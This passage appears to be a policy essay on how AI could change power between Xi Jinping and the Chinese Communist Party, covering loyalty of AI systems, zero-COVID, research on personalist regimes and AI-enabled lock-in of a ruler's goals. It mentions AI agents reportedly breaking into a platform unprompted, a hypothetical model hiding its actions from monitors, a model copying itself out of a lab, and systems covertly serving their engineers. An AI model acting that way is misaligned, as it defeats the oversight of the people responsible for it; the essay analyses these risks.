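Nearly all the people caught in these cases were minor officials. The most senior was Li Yong, a former general manager of the state oil company CNOOC. Yang reports that investigators used data analysis to trace Li's business partners, but they also worked through decades of his records and many foreign-language documents. There is no public evidence that an AI system has exposed a member of the Politburo.

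With these systems, Xi depends less on a county chief's honesty but more on the investigator who reads the alerts about that chief.

### Whom an AI system would obey

In May 2024 a research institute under China's internet regulator presented a chatbot trained on Xi Jinping Thought, which it had built for internal use. According to The Independent's *China's latest AI chatbot is trained on President Xi Jinping's political ideology*, six of its seven databases were mostly about information technology and only one contained Xi's doctrine. The chatbot could outline reports, summarise information and translate. Western media wrote about it as though it would speak for Xi, but Table.Media (2024) called it an aid to digital administration in which Xi's philosophy was secondary.

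Training a chatbot only on Xi's speeches would teach it his ideas, but would not necessarily make it obey him. Whom an AI system obeys depends on how its developers train it, who can change its instructions and who can switch it off. For example, these factors would determine whether a system managing police operations would follow an order from Xi to prepare the arrest of a Standing Committee member before the Politburo had discussed the case.

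| Whom the developers made it obey | What it does with Xi's order |
|---|---|
| The Party's rules | Waits for a decision by the Politburo |
| The general secretary, whoever that is | Prepares the arrest, and would do the same for a successor |
| Xi by name | Prepares the arrest, and would still obey him if the Central Committee had replaced him |
| The police minister | Waits for the minister |
| Its own engineers, in secret | Appears to obey, unless the engineers want something else |

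Training an AI system on the Party constitution would not determine whether it obeys Xi or the Party's institutions, because the constitution's ban on decisions by one person conflicts with the duty to uphold Xi as the core. Human officials can cope with this contradiction by avoiding cases where it matters. The system's developers would have to decide which duty comes first, or leave the system to behave unpredictably.

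No public evidence shows that a Chinese developer has trained a system to obey Xi personally, and it is doubtful that anyone could do so reliably. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI, one of the world's leading laboratories, broke into the Hugging Face platform, although OpenAI had not told them to. A ruler who had replaced his officials with AI would have few people left to help him if the AI stopped obeying.

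### What the leader would learn from AI

Officials hide bad news from a leader who punishes people for bringing it. AI could let the leader bypass some of these officials. The colonel in the earlier example could not have hidden the faults in his missile launchers if sensors on them had sent data directly to Beijing. Zero Trust could check satellite images to see whether an official had built the village road he was given money for. This works for things machines can measure, provided the people who install and maintain the sensors have no reason to tamper with them.

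AI is less useful for finding out what people think. People who fear punishment do not write down their real opinions, so a model trained on what they write learns little about them. The political scientist Eddie Yang makes this argument in a working paper, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, and tests it with data on censorship in China. AI became less accurate at identifying posts to censor as earlier censorship and repression increased, and the loss was greater in a crisis, when people suddenly spoke their minds. Adding more data did not easily solve the problem.

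Gaps in an AI system's data matter most when a leader is in danger. A system trained on years of loyal messages from generals will have few examples of what a disloyal general writes. It may catch a careless plotter, but it could also report no threat because nobody has said anything unusual.

Xi's staff could give him a model with access to police files and without the restrictions that often make public Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions. But the engineers who prepared it would have much the same problem as the colonel. If the model's answers indicated that a favourite policy was failing, Xi might ask who had trained it. The engineers would be safer if its answers supported his views, and he could not easily tell that they had made it do so.

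### The people who would run the machines

A leader who used AI in place of officials would still need engineers to maintain the models, technicians to keep the data centres running and guards to protect them. There would be far fewer of these people than officials, but they would be harder to replace.

The calculation used for the Politburo shows that a leader could have to spend more on loyalty even if he depended on fewer people. Suppose his power depended on eight people who could change the AI system's instructions or shut it down, and only 40 people in China had both the skills and the security clearance for these jobs. A defector would have a one in five chance of a lasting place under a new leader. The leader would then have to spend 24 per cent of his budget to keep the eight loyal, compared with 21 per cent for a Politburo of 24.

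The leader could reduce the specialists' leverage by training more of them, or by dividing the work so that no small group could shut down the system. He could also threaten them, and travel restrictions on AI staff and their families already give the authorities some hold over them. AI may make specialists less scarce, since it does a growing share of the programming and research behind new models. If it could also maintain and check itself, the eight specialists might become as easy to replace as a provincial party secretary.

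Other leaders could turn the same tools on Xi's circle. The discipline commission could search the property records of his secretaries and bodyguards as easily as those of a county chief. If the system also logged every search, and all seven Standing Committee members could read the log, a member would find out that Xi was investigating him before the police arrived and could warn the others. Xi is unlikely to allow such a log, and the commission's staff have a duty to defend him. A new general secretary who depended on his colleagues' support might have to accept one.

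### When AI would make a leader independent

AI could free a Chinese leader from depending on his officials only if three conditions were all met. His machines would have to be able to defeat any soldiers and police who turned against him. They would have to keep working through a crisis even if the specialists who run them stayed home. He would also need a way to check whom the machines obeyed without trusting the people who built them. As far as is publicly known, China meets none of these conditions in December 2026.

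If any one of them failed, somebody could still bargain with him. A leader with obedient drones but no way to check their loyalty would depend on their programmers, and one with perfectly loyal software but ordinary police would depend on the police. Those who expect dependence to continue are therefore right as long as people still do even one essential job, although the person doing it may be an obscure engineer rather than a member of the Politburo.

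Officials would be better able to protect their power if AI took over these jobs slowly and in public, because generals and ministers would see their value falling and could demand guarantees or act against the leader while he still needed them. If a secret project made rapid progress, he might no longer need them by the time they understood what it could do. Their best opportunity to insist on shared control would come at the start, when he still needed chips and electricity from the ministries and guards from the army.

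## Where Xi's goals and the Party's interests could diverge

Xi Jinping and other officials usually want the same things from AI. Xi can rule only through the Party, and the officials would lose their posts, and perhaps their freedom, if it fell.

Xi has set out his goals in speeches, but the Party's interests have to be inferred. This section assumes they are whatever would serve most Party officials no matter who leads the Party: staying in power, safe careers, economic growth and an orderly succession.

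### What Xi has said he wants

*Hold High the Great Banner of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics*, Xi's (2022) report to that year's Party congress, sets goals for three dates. The army must meet the goals for its centenary in 2027. By 2035, income per person should match that of a mid-level developed country. By the middle of the century, around the People's Republic's centenary in 2049, China should lead the world in overall national strength. The report also calls unification with Taiwan a "historic mission" and a requirement of "national rejuvenation", Xi's phrase for China's return to greatness.

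Xi has acted as if he wanted a place beside Mao Zedong in Party history, though he has not publicly asked for one. He had his thought written into the Party constitution while in office and oversaw the third resolution on the Party's history. Pei (2022) found that past achievements took up 6,800 of the 32,400 characters in Xi's 2022 report, compared with 4,000 of 29,000 in Hu Jintao's 2012 report. Pei thinks Xi was probably strengthening the case for his third term.

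Xi's statements about AI fit these goals. In April 2025 he told the Politburo that China must "win superiority" in AI and use it to speed up research in every science, according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). That November he led a session on policing online discussion, described in Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025). Its American translators concluded that he sees AI as more of a help than a threat to the Party's control of the internet. In July 2026, in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi 2026), he called AI a new engine of economic growth.

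Almost any provincial Party secretary could support all of this, because growth brings in tax revenue and control of online discussion protects every official. Differences appear when a goal has a deadline or requires sacrifices.

### How zero-COVID became Xi's policy

From 2020 until December 2022, China tried to stamp out every COVID-19 outbreak with mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns. Xi made this effort his own in February 2020, when he called for a "people's war" against the virus (The Japan Times, 2022). For two years the policy suited nearly everyone in the Party, because reported deaths were very low and the economy recovered strongly in 2021.

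In 2022 the Omicron variant spread too fast for these methods. *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid* (Pei, 2023) describes the costs. The economy barely grew in the second quarter. Twenty-one provinces whose revenue had been rising before March reported falling revenue afterwards. Health spending rose by nearly 18 per cent over the year, and Pei attributes about 229 billion yuan ($33 billion) of the increase to zero-COVID. Local governments paid most of it. The head of one Beijing sub-district told Reuters that the sub-district had run out of money to pay testing companies and security firms (*Li Qiang*, 2023).

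The Party seldom publishes what Xi tells the Politburo Standing Committee. In 2022 it published summaries of three meetings, and he defended zero-COVID at each. In May, during Shanghai's two-month lockdown, he said the policy followed from the Party's nature and told members to fight anyone who questioned it. In July the Politburo said officials must judge the policy in political terms.

This made it dangerous to prepare for the policy's end. Pei argues that a local official who stocked up on fever medicine, or pushed harder to vaccinate the elderly, could have seemed to doubt the policy and therefore Xi. Some officials falsified the figures. One employee of a disease-control centre in a large city told Reuters about cutting reported infections by up to half.

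By mid-2022, the Party needed revenue and the public's patience, while Xi needed zero-COVID, a policy closely identified with him, to look successful until the October congress gave him a third term.

### The protests and the sudden exit

Reuters based its account of the exit from zero-COVID on interviews with more than half a dozen unnamed people. Planning began within days of the congress. In late October Wang Huning, a member of the Standing Committee, asked medical experts how many people would die in the worst case and told them to draw up several timetables. Officials hoped to declare a return to normal in March. On 11 November the government relaxed some rules, but infections rose and Xi wavered. While travelling in Southeast Asia, he ordered officials to carry out zero-COVID "unswervingly", and some cities tightened their rules again.

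After Xi came home on 19 November, he pressed for a slower reopening. Li Qiang, who had just become the Party's second-ranking leader and headed its COVID task force, resisted. A deadly fire in Xinjiang then set off protests in many cities on 26 and 27 November. On 7 December the government dropped most restrictions.

Pei thinks Xi decided on 27 November to abandon zero-COVID. That morning a front-page commentary in the *People's Daily* promised to maintain the policy, and the next day's commentary, under the same pen name, did not mention it. Pei infers that the Standing Committee held an unannounced meeting in between. He thinks costs had already doomed the policy, and that the protests made the exit sudden rather than gradual. Yanzhong Huang, a global health specialist quoted by CNN (2022), gives the protests more weight, because just before they began officials had been reimposing restrictions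 they had eased.

The story about Li bears on whether anyone can refuse Xi. If it is true, Li held out against Xi on a policy Xi cared about, became premier four months later and still has the job. That would make it the strongest known case of a colleague who refused Xi and kept his career. But this part of the account comes from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not establish how Xi reacted. The article appeared days before Li became premier, when his friends had good reason to make him look decisive. It also says Xi had let Li, an old ally, take charge, so Xi may have chosen not to overrule him.

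During the exit from zero-Covid, the authorities counted nearly 60,000 hospital deaths in about five weeks, while the toll estimated in models Pei cites was between 1 million and 1.5 million in two months. In February 2023 the Standing Committee called the exit a miracle in human history. Xi's position survived, as Neil Thomas had predicted in ChinaFile's *Where Does Xi Jinping Go from Here?* (2023).

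### Whether a collective leadership would have left sooner

Asia Times (2023) argues that Xi removed a safeguard the Party had adopted after Mao, which was to attribute decisions to committees so that no single leader had to answer for them. Seven leaders who share the blame for a policy can drop it without any of them admitting a personal mistake.

The timing supports this. Officials began planning an exit from zero-COVID within days of the congress, although they had known about Omicron and its costs for months. They seem to have been waiting for the congress to end rather than for new information.

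Comparisons with other countries help less. Australia and New Zealand gave up zero-COVID in 2021 and Taiwan did so in May 2022, but all three hold free elections. Vietnam, a communist state whose leaders share power more than China's do, is a closer match. It abandoned the policy in the autumn of 2021, after months of lockdown had failed to contain an earlier variant. However, Vietnam is only one case, and it is poorer than China, so it could less easily afford to continue.

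There are also good reasons to think a committee would have hesitated to reopen. Too few of China's elderly were vaccinated, and health officials made vaccinating them the main benchmark for reopening. Any leadership also wants calm before a Party congress. Li Keqiang and Wang Yang, who owed Xi less than their successors do, sat on the Standing Committee until October 2022. There is no public sign that either opposed the policy, though they may have been afraid to. Collective leadership also doesn't guarantee honest reporting. In early 2003, when power was much more widely shared, officials hid the SARS epidemic for months.

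A collective leadership would probably have abandoned zero-COVID some months earlier, perhaps in the summer of 2022. It is even more likely to have let officials prepare, since stockpiling medicine would not have looked like an attack on the leader. But it might have carried out the change more slowly. Xi went from defending zero-COVID to abandoning it in under a month, while a committee that needed consensus could have taken months to agree.

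### Taiwan and Xi's age

An invasion is harder to call off than a health policy, which a leader can abandon in a month. In January 2019, Xi said in *Strive for China's National Rejuvenation and Peaceful Reunification* (Xi 2021) that China and Taiwan should not let their political differences pass "from one generation to the next". He will be 82 in 2035 and would be 96 in 2049, so another leader will get the credit if unification waits until the middle of the century.

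Most officials have no such deadline. As long as Taiwan does not declare independence, waiting does them little harm, but a lost war could bring down the Party. IGCC's *The Shadow of the Thucydides Trap after China's Fifth Plenum*, an essay by the political scientist James Lee, argues that a costly war would make national rejuvenation impossible.

Xi would lose more than anyone from a defeat, however, so his place in history is a reason for caution as well as haste. His speeches do not set a date. CSIS's *China's 20th Party Congress Report* found no timetable in Xi's 2022 report to the congress, although many people have inferred a mid-century deadline because he ties unification to rejuvenation. Chen Jie, a political scientist quoted in South China Morning Post's *Beijing will do its utmost for peaceful reunification with Taiwan*, had expected Xi to link unification to 2035 or 2049 and noted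 that he did not. On 12 November 2026 Xi again promised peaceful unification, this time without mentioning force, according to Reuters' *China's Xi says Taiwan 'reunification' must happen as history cannot be stopped* (2026). None of this is strong evidence of patience, since a leader planning a war would be unlikely to announce it. The purges are better evidence, because they suggest that Xi does not trust the army he would need to fight one.

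AI could widen the difference between Xi's goals and the Party's interests. If it gave China a military lead that seemed likely to last ten years, officials could wait to see whether Taiwan gave way, but Xi might not live or stay in power that long.

### Growth, an heir and officials' jobs

Security has become much more prominent under Xi. Pei counted four uses of "national security" in Hu's 2012 report and 29 in Xi's 2022 report. Asia Society's *China's Political-Economy, Foreign and Security Policy* adds that Xi embraced a more Marxist economic policy even as growth faltered.

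Officials do not necessarily object to Xi's emphasis on security, because he wants above all to secure the Party's own rule. They have more reason to object when security cuts into local budgets, as it did in 2022. Xi also puts security ahead of growth only up to a point. His 2022 report calls development the Party's top priority, and he accepted the retreat from the crackdown on platform companies once the economy weakened. In ChinaFile's *Xi Jinping's Three Balancing Acts* (2023), Thomas expected policy to keep swinging between Xi's ideological agenda and the need for growth.

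The conflict over a successor is sharper, because officials would benefit from knowing whom to back, while Xi has good reasons not to name one.

Automation threatens officials more gradually. In February 2025 the Futian district of Shenzhen introduced AI "employees" to handle paperwork. Gao Zeng, a local official, told China Daily that they would only assist civil servants, and that each would have a human supervisor responsible for everything it did. A year later the district launched a second version capable of "autonomous decision-making", according to China Daily's *Shenzhen's Futian district launches AI platform to advance government operational efficiency* (2026). If the supervision rule still applies, the supervisors keep their jobs but are responsible for decisions they may not have made.

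Xi wants AI used throughout the economy, but local Party officials also have to deal with the people it puts out of work and calm any protests. AP's *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (2026) describes a Beijing programmer, Fei Zhaojun, whose boss asked him whether AI could soon do coding jobs. Two weeks later the company dismissed him and about 160 colleagues. ChinaTalk's *China on AI Job Loss* reports that the newspaper of the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, has discussed laws to manage such losses.

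### The case that Xi's aims are the Party's own

Nearly all of Xi's goals are older than his rule. Adam notes in *40 Years of the "Message to Compatriots in Taiwan"* that the state constitution has long called unification with Taiwan a "sacred duty". Jiang Zemin told the 2002 Party congress that the Taiwan question could not drag on indefinitely. In 2005, under Hu Jintao, the legislature passed a law that authorises "non-peaceful means" against secession. Pei compared the Taiwan passages in the congress reports of 2012, 2017 and 2022 and found harsher language but mostly the same policy.

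If this view is right, a successor would keep Xi's goals, and it would matter less which of them controlled AI. The evidence for continuity is strong on aims but weaker on timing. The 1987 congress adopted Deng Xiaoping's plan for China to reach the income level of a mid-level developed country by the middle of this century. Xi has set much the same goal for 2035, about 15 years earlier. A successor who took over in 2032 at 58 would be 75 in 2049, younger than Xi will be at the end of a fourth term, so he could want Taiwan as much as Xi does but be in less of a hurry.

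### What each would probably ask of AI first

No document lists these requests. They are inferences from Xi's speeches and from how officials have behaved.

| Subject | Xi | Most officials |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | Find the disloyal and those who ignore orders | Help with paperwork, leave decisions and posts alone |
| Taiwan | Forces that could win while he is in office | Forces that deter independence without a war |
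| Economy | Chips and research that withstand sanctions, even at some cost to growth | Higher tax revenue with few dismissals |
| Succession | Systems that nobody can turn against him | Systems that pass intact to the next leader |

Xi would probably use AI on officials first. All his other goals depend on his staying in power and on people carrying out his orders, and he complained publicly in October 2026 that many do not. A collective leadership would probably start with the economy, because growth helps all its members without giving any of them something to use against the others.

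How scarce computing power was allocated would reveal more about who was in charge than a new public surveillance system would, since both Xi and the Party would want AI to watch the public. Suppose a state data centre had room for one large project next year, either searching officials' messages or raising factory output in Liaoning. Xi would have good reason to choose the search, but a committee whose own members' messages would be searched would almost certainly choose the factories.

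## How personal and institutional control differ in risk-taking and durability

Xi Jinping and a collective leadership could want the same thing from AI but take different risks to get it. Political scientists have compared how often dictatorships since 1946 have started conflicts, sought nuclear weapons and collapsed. They found that rulers whom nobody can restrain take bigger risks, and that regimes built on an old, well-organised party last longer than most. None of these studies covers AI, and few of the countries in them are much like China.

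### Which dictatorships start conflicts

Weeks (2012), in *Strongmen and Straw Men*, classifies dictatorships by whether insiders can punish the leader and whether civilians or military officers dominate. She then compares how often each type started military disputes between 1946 and 1999.

| | Insiders can punish the leader | Nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians dominate | "Machine": no more warlike than a democracy | "Boss": more warlike |
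| Officers dominate | "Junta": more warlike | "Strongman": more warlike |

Officers restrain a leader less than civilians do because they are readier to see force as a solution. Bosses and strongmen have no one to restrain them, and Weeks adds that the men who reach such positions tend to favor force. That point fits Xi less well than it fits Saddam Hussein, since Xi rose through decades of provincial administration. In her terms, Hu Jintao's China was a machine, and Xi, if he is a personalist ruler, is a boss.

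Earlier work pointed the same way. Butler (2004), in *The Conflict Behavior of Authoritarian Regimes*, reports that single-party regimes had seemed somewhat more peaceful than other dictatorships, and personalist regimes more prone to conflict. But that work and Weeks's both use data that Barbara Geddes collected, so they are not fully independent.

### Personal rulers and nuclear weapons

A nuclear programme resembles an AI race more than a border clash does, because it takes years, costs a great deal and depends on scientists. Most earlier research found that democracies and dictatorships sought the bomb about equally often. Way and Weeks (2012), in *Making it Personal*, thought this was because scholars had grouped all dictatorships together, so they examined personalist ones separately for 1946 to 2009.

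Researchers disagree about when some nuclear weapons programmes began, so Way and Weeks used two lists of dates. On one list, personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 7 per cent of their years in power, compared with 2.1 per cent for all other governments. On the other, the figures were 5.4 and 2.7 per cent.

Dangerous surroundings might explain both personal rule and an interest in the bomb, so Way and Weeks adjusted for a country's number of neighbours, which its style of government cannot change. They left past conflicts out of their main models because personal rulers cause some of them, and adjusting for them would distort the estimate. After further adjustments for military resources and income, a personalist regime's odds of pursuing the bomb were about five times those of other governments on one list and six times on the other.

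Those odds count every year of effort, so a programme that drags on through incompetence can raise them. Libya tried from 1970 to 2003 and never got a weapon. Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016), which compares Libya with Iraq, notes that some dictators came close and others failed spectacularly. Way and Weeks therefore also estimated how likely each government was to start a programme. In the simplest version, personalist regimes were about 2.5 times as likely to start one in any given year. This estimate is based on only 17 programmes (15 on the other list), and some versions are not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

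Way and Weeks suggest that nuclear weapons appeal to such rulers partly because they do not require strong generals. A ruler who builds a good army gives power to commanders who might overthrow him. Saddam Hussein feared a coup so much that he limited contact even between senior officers, which made it almost impossible for them to plan or train together. Nuclear scientists and data-centre engineers command no troops. Xi has purged much of his high command, so military AI could appeal to him for the same reason.

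### Punishment, bad news and the cost of losing office

In October 1962, Nikita Khrushchev's decision to put nuclear missiles in Cuba brought the Soviet Union close to war with the United States. Two years later his colleagues removed him, partly for reckless decisions of this kind. They had not stopped him from deploying the missiles, so the threat of punishment is an incomplete safeguard. But his successor, Leonid Brezhnev, knew that his colleagues could remove him too.

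Stalin had no such colleagues, and he also had trouble getting honest reports. By the spring of 1941, he had ordered many of his intelligence officers shot or imprisoned. When agents repeatedly warned that spring that Germany was about to attack, the head of military intelligence, Filipp Golikov, passed the warnings on but suggested that much of the information was false, which was what Stalin believed. The invasion in June caught the Soviet army unprepared.

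A ruler also considers what would happen to him if he lost power. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, found that 69 per cent of ousted personalist rulers faced exile, prison or death, compared with 37 per cent of leaders ousted from party regimes. After transitions to democracy, 80 per cent of party-regime leaders escaped those fates, but only 36 per cent of personalist rulers did.

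A ruler has good reason to avoid a war he might lose while he is secure, but he may gamble on one if he already expects to fall, because defeat can hardly make his own future worse.

If Xi fell, his prospects would depend a good deal on whether the Party survived. Hua Guofeng lost the leadership to Deng Xiaoping but kept a seat on the Central Committee until 2002. But Xi has jailed many more people than Hua did, so he may not want to rely on that precedent.

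### How long party regimes last

Geddes and colleagues identified 280 authoritarian regimes between 1946 and 2010. The median regime lasted 14 years, but the median for personalist and military regimes was eight. Regimes run through dominant parties last about twice as long as the others, according to Al Majalla's *Paths to Power*. If the risk of collapse were the same every year, a median of eight years would mean an 8.3 per cent risk each year, and a median of 14 years would mean 4.8 per cent.

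Geddes and colleagues used the yearly personalism index in their 2018 book to study what happens when one man takes over a strong party. They also identified "inherited" parties, which had fought elections or an insurgency before the regime began. The Chinese Communist Party qualifies because it won a civil war in 1949.

Under leaders who scored lowest on personalism, regimes with an inherited party were 9 percentage points less likely to collapse in a given year than regimes without one, but this advantage disappeared under leaders who scored highest. In military regimes, personalism made collapse less likely, because a strongman stops officers from overthrowing one another.

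The methods that keep a party's leader safe damage the party. He removes the ablest politicians, moves officials around before they can build a following, and values loyalty over competence. Officials who expect to be his next victims steal while they can and move money abroad for their families. These methods reduce open conflict at the top during his lifetime, but leave his successors with weak organisations and little practice in bargaining with one another.

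Geddes and colleagues found that regimes with an inherited party were also less likely to collapse in an economic crisis. They defined a crisis as an average fall in income per person of more than 2 per cent a year over two years. They think local party networks let leaders direct help to the people most able to overthrow them. This strength, which Xi inherited rather than created, would matter if AI put millions of Chinese out of work.

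### What follows a dictator's death

Nearly half of dictators' departures (47.5 per cent) coincided with the end of the regime. In the 465 departures that Geddes and colleagues examined, moving from the lowest to the highest personalism score raised the probability of the two coinciding by more than 50 per cent.

After assassins killed the Dominican dictator Rafael Trujillo in 1961, for example, his civilian president, Joaquín Balaguer, took over smoothly. But the army, Trujillo's relatives and Balaguer's faction could not agree on how to share power, and the regime ended within a year.

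Geddes and colleagues studied 40 regimes whose first dictator had died naturally in office, and found that the more power he had concentrated, the harder it was for his circle to keep control. They compared his average personalism score over his last three years with how long the regime survived after his death. Natural deaths are a cleaner test than assassinations or coups, which may succeed because the regime is already weak.

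This danger is easy to exaggerate. In *When Dictators Die*, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz counted 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and the regime survived the death in 92 per cent of cases. The two findings are compatible, since a regime can survive its leader's death and still fall a few years later.

Clear rules of succession seem to help regimes last. The political scientists Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell studied 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800 and found that kings were more likely to keep their thrones where the eldest son inherited. Sékou Touré governed Guinea from independence without a clear rule of succession, and when he died in March 1984, the army seized power within ten days.

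### How well these findings fit China

Most of the personalist rulers in these studies governed small or poor countries without a party like China's. Geddes and colleagues name Stalin, Mao and Kim Il-sung as having concentrated power despite having an inherited party. The Soviet Union lasted 38 years after Stalin's death, while the People's Republic has so far lasted 50 years after Mao's and North Korea 32 years after Kim's. Three cases prove little, but they are much closer to Xi's situation than Trujillo's or Touré's, and they suggest that the Party would survive Xi's death.

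The same rulers also count as evidence for different regime types, depending on how researchers classify them. Way and Weeks treat Stalin and Mao as personalist dictators. In Geddes's older classification, both led single-party regimes, so the long survival of those regimes raises the average for party rule. Way and Weeks also count Mao's nuclear bomb project as personalist, although his colleagues seem to have supported it in 1955.

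It is also uncertain whether personalism causes the outcomes that follow it. Geddes and colleagues expect dictators to gather power in response to their own prospects of survival, which outsiders cannot observe. They do not claim to show that personalism changes how long a regime lasts. Xi took over after a scandal had shaken the leadership. If the Party ran into trouble after him, the cause might be the weaknesses that led his colleagues to accept a strong leader.

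Some of China's risk-taking would probably occur under any leader. China has 14 land neighbours, and countries with more neighbours are more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Deng invaded Vietnam in 1979 even though he had to share power with other veterans.

These objections weaken the numerical estimates more than the explanation behind them. A fivefold difference in odds between Libya and Sweden is a poor basis for predicting what Beijing will do. But a leader in any country has a reason to listen to colleagues who can dismiss him, and Xi's colleagues apparently cannot dismiss him.

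### Racing to build AI, and stopping

Suppose a state laboratory is training a model to direct drones, and the leadership wants it ready by the army's next major exercise. In testing, the engineers find that the model sometimes hides its actions from the people monitoring it. They need eight months to fix this, and an American laboratory may pull ahead in the meantime.

A personal ruler can start such a project with less resistance. Kim Jong-il kept paying for nuclear weapons while North Koreans starved, and no finance minister could stop him. In China, a committee containing the premier and the patrons of several ministries would at least have to argue about the cost. The committee might still approve the project, particularly if all its members feared the United States.

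The difference is probably greater for safeguards. If Xi had set the deadline himself, a laboratory director who reported the hidden actions would be reporting that Xi's plan had failed. The director could instead describe them as a minor fault and promise to deal with it after the exercise. A committee member whose ministry had lost money or engineers to the project would have a reason to ask for the test results, and could use them without attacking the general secretary. This works only if the members have some independence, because seven men who all owe their jobs to Xi might prefer not to see the results.

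Once the leadership knows that an AI training run is dangerous, personal rule has an advantage. Xi could halt the training the same day, and he showed with zero-COVID that he can drop a policy he has publicly defended. A committee would first have to agree, and its members may avoid raising the issue for fear of being blamed for the money already spent.

Soviet history has examples of both collective and personal rule delaying the end of a war. A handful of Politburo members decided to invade Afghanistan in December 1979, and the last Soviet troops left in February 1989, after three general secretaries had died in office. In Korea, Stalin encouraged his Chinese and North Korean allies to keep fighting while armistice talks dragged on. Within weeks of his death in March 1953, his successors decided to end the war, and the two sides signed an armistice in July. Stalin had been able to hold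 up a settlement on his own, and he could also have ordered one sooner.

Xi could probably accept limits on AI in an agreement with Washington faster than a divided Politburo could. But if he could stop a project alone, he could also restart it alone, so American negotiators would have to ask what would keep him to the agreement. A deal that several ministries and the army had helped to negotiate would be slower to reach and more awkward to abandon.

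For most policies, a quick reversal makes up for some bad decisions. This would work less well with very capable AI, because an order to stop is of little use once a model has copied itself outside the laboratory. Caution beforehand therefore matters more than a quick response, so the risk from accidents is probably greater under personal control.

### Whether AI could keep a dead ruler's orders in force

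Personal rule has so far lasted no longer than the ruler's life. After Mao died in September 1976, Hua Guofeng promised to uphold all of Mao's policies and follow all his instructions. By the end of 1978, Deng and his allies had discredited that promise, and no one was strong enough to enforce Mao's wishes.

Lukas Finnveden, who also worked on *AI-Enabled Coups*, argues with Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could provide the enforcer. They consider systems that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

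1. Computers can store a detailed description of someone's goals and keep many copies in different places. By comparing the copies, they can correct errors before these spread.
2. A written law cannot foresee every case, but a stored AI system that understood the goals could judge new ones. If later systems seemed to drift, the regime could run the original again and ask it.
3. AI systems with the same goals could replace the officials, soldiers and police. They would not grow old, and the regime could test them for loyalty far more thoroughly than it can test people.
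4. If no rival had comparable power, neither a rebellion nor a foreign army could remove the regime.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that it is technically feasible, though not necessarily likely, for such a regime to pursue its goals for millions of years, perhaps much longer.

The arithmetic shows how much the machines would have to improve on people. For an even chance of lasting T years under a constant yearly risk of collapse p:

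(1 − p)^T = 0.5

To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime would need an annual risk of collapse of about one in 1.4 million. The median regime since 1946 faced a risk of nearly 5 per cent a year, about 70,000 times as high. An even chance of lasting just 500 years would require cutting that risk to about 0.14 per cent. The argument therefore holds only if AI removes almost every cause of collapse, including mistakes in the AI itself.

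The argument that AI could preserve a ruler's goals after his death assumes that developers can give a system exactly the goals he wants. This is its weakest assumption at present, because they still cannot do so reliably. The system would also preserve any error that looked harmless in the ruler's lifetime, and he would not be there to notice it.

The fourth step would be hard for China to satisfy. The United States has the strongest models, and a regime has to adapt to its rivals. If Xi's instructions required a policy that was losing an arms race, his AI systems would have to break those instructions or risk defeat. A world government, or a country so far ahead that nobody could threaten it, would not have this problem.

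The handover at Xi's death might be even riskier. If Xi can correct the system while he is alive, it must accept changes from whoever has the right access, and a colleague who obtained that access could rewrite its instructions within hours of his death. Xi could prevent this by making the system impossible to change, but then he could not correct it himself. He would have to trust it completely before he died, and he has rarely trusted anyone that much.

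A committee could use the technology as well as a dictator could. The Standing Committee could order an AI system to preserve the Party's monopoly on power and to remove any general secretary who tried to rule alone. Such a system might be easier to establish than a dictator's, because its founders would not all die at once and could keep defending it through the early years. It could also keep the Party in power long after most Chinese people wanted something else.

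### Which controller is worse

| Measure | Worse controller | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a conflict or a risky AI project | Personal ruler | Moderate: many countries, few great powers |
| Skipping safeguards and missing bad news | Personal ruler | Moderate for war, inferred for AI |
| Failing to stop a project known to be dangerous | Institution | Weak: a few cases that point both ways |
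| Turmoil when the leader leaves | Personal ruler | Moderate, weaker where the party is old and strong |
| Keeping a harmful system going for generations | Institution, without advanced AI | Fairly strong |
| Making a harmful system permanent | Neither clearly | Speculative |

Which kind of control is safer depends partly on how dangerous AI turns out to be. If the main danger is a rushed system that escapes control or starts a war, a Politburo that can overrule its general secretary is much safer than a leader who decides alone. If AI stays under control and the main danger is long-lasting repression, the Party's ability to replace its leaders smoothly can help that repression outlast any one of them.

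China could also end up with the drawbacks of both, combining the risk-taking of personal control with the durability of institutional control. Xi could choose the risks largely alone while he is in office, and the Party could keep his surveillance systems running for decades, as it has kept much of what Mao built. A successor would have little reason to switch them off, since he would need to know which of Xi's followers were plotting against him.
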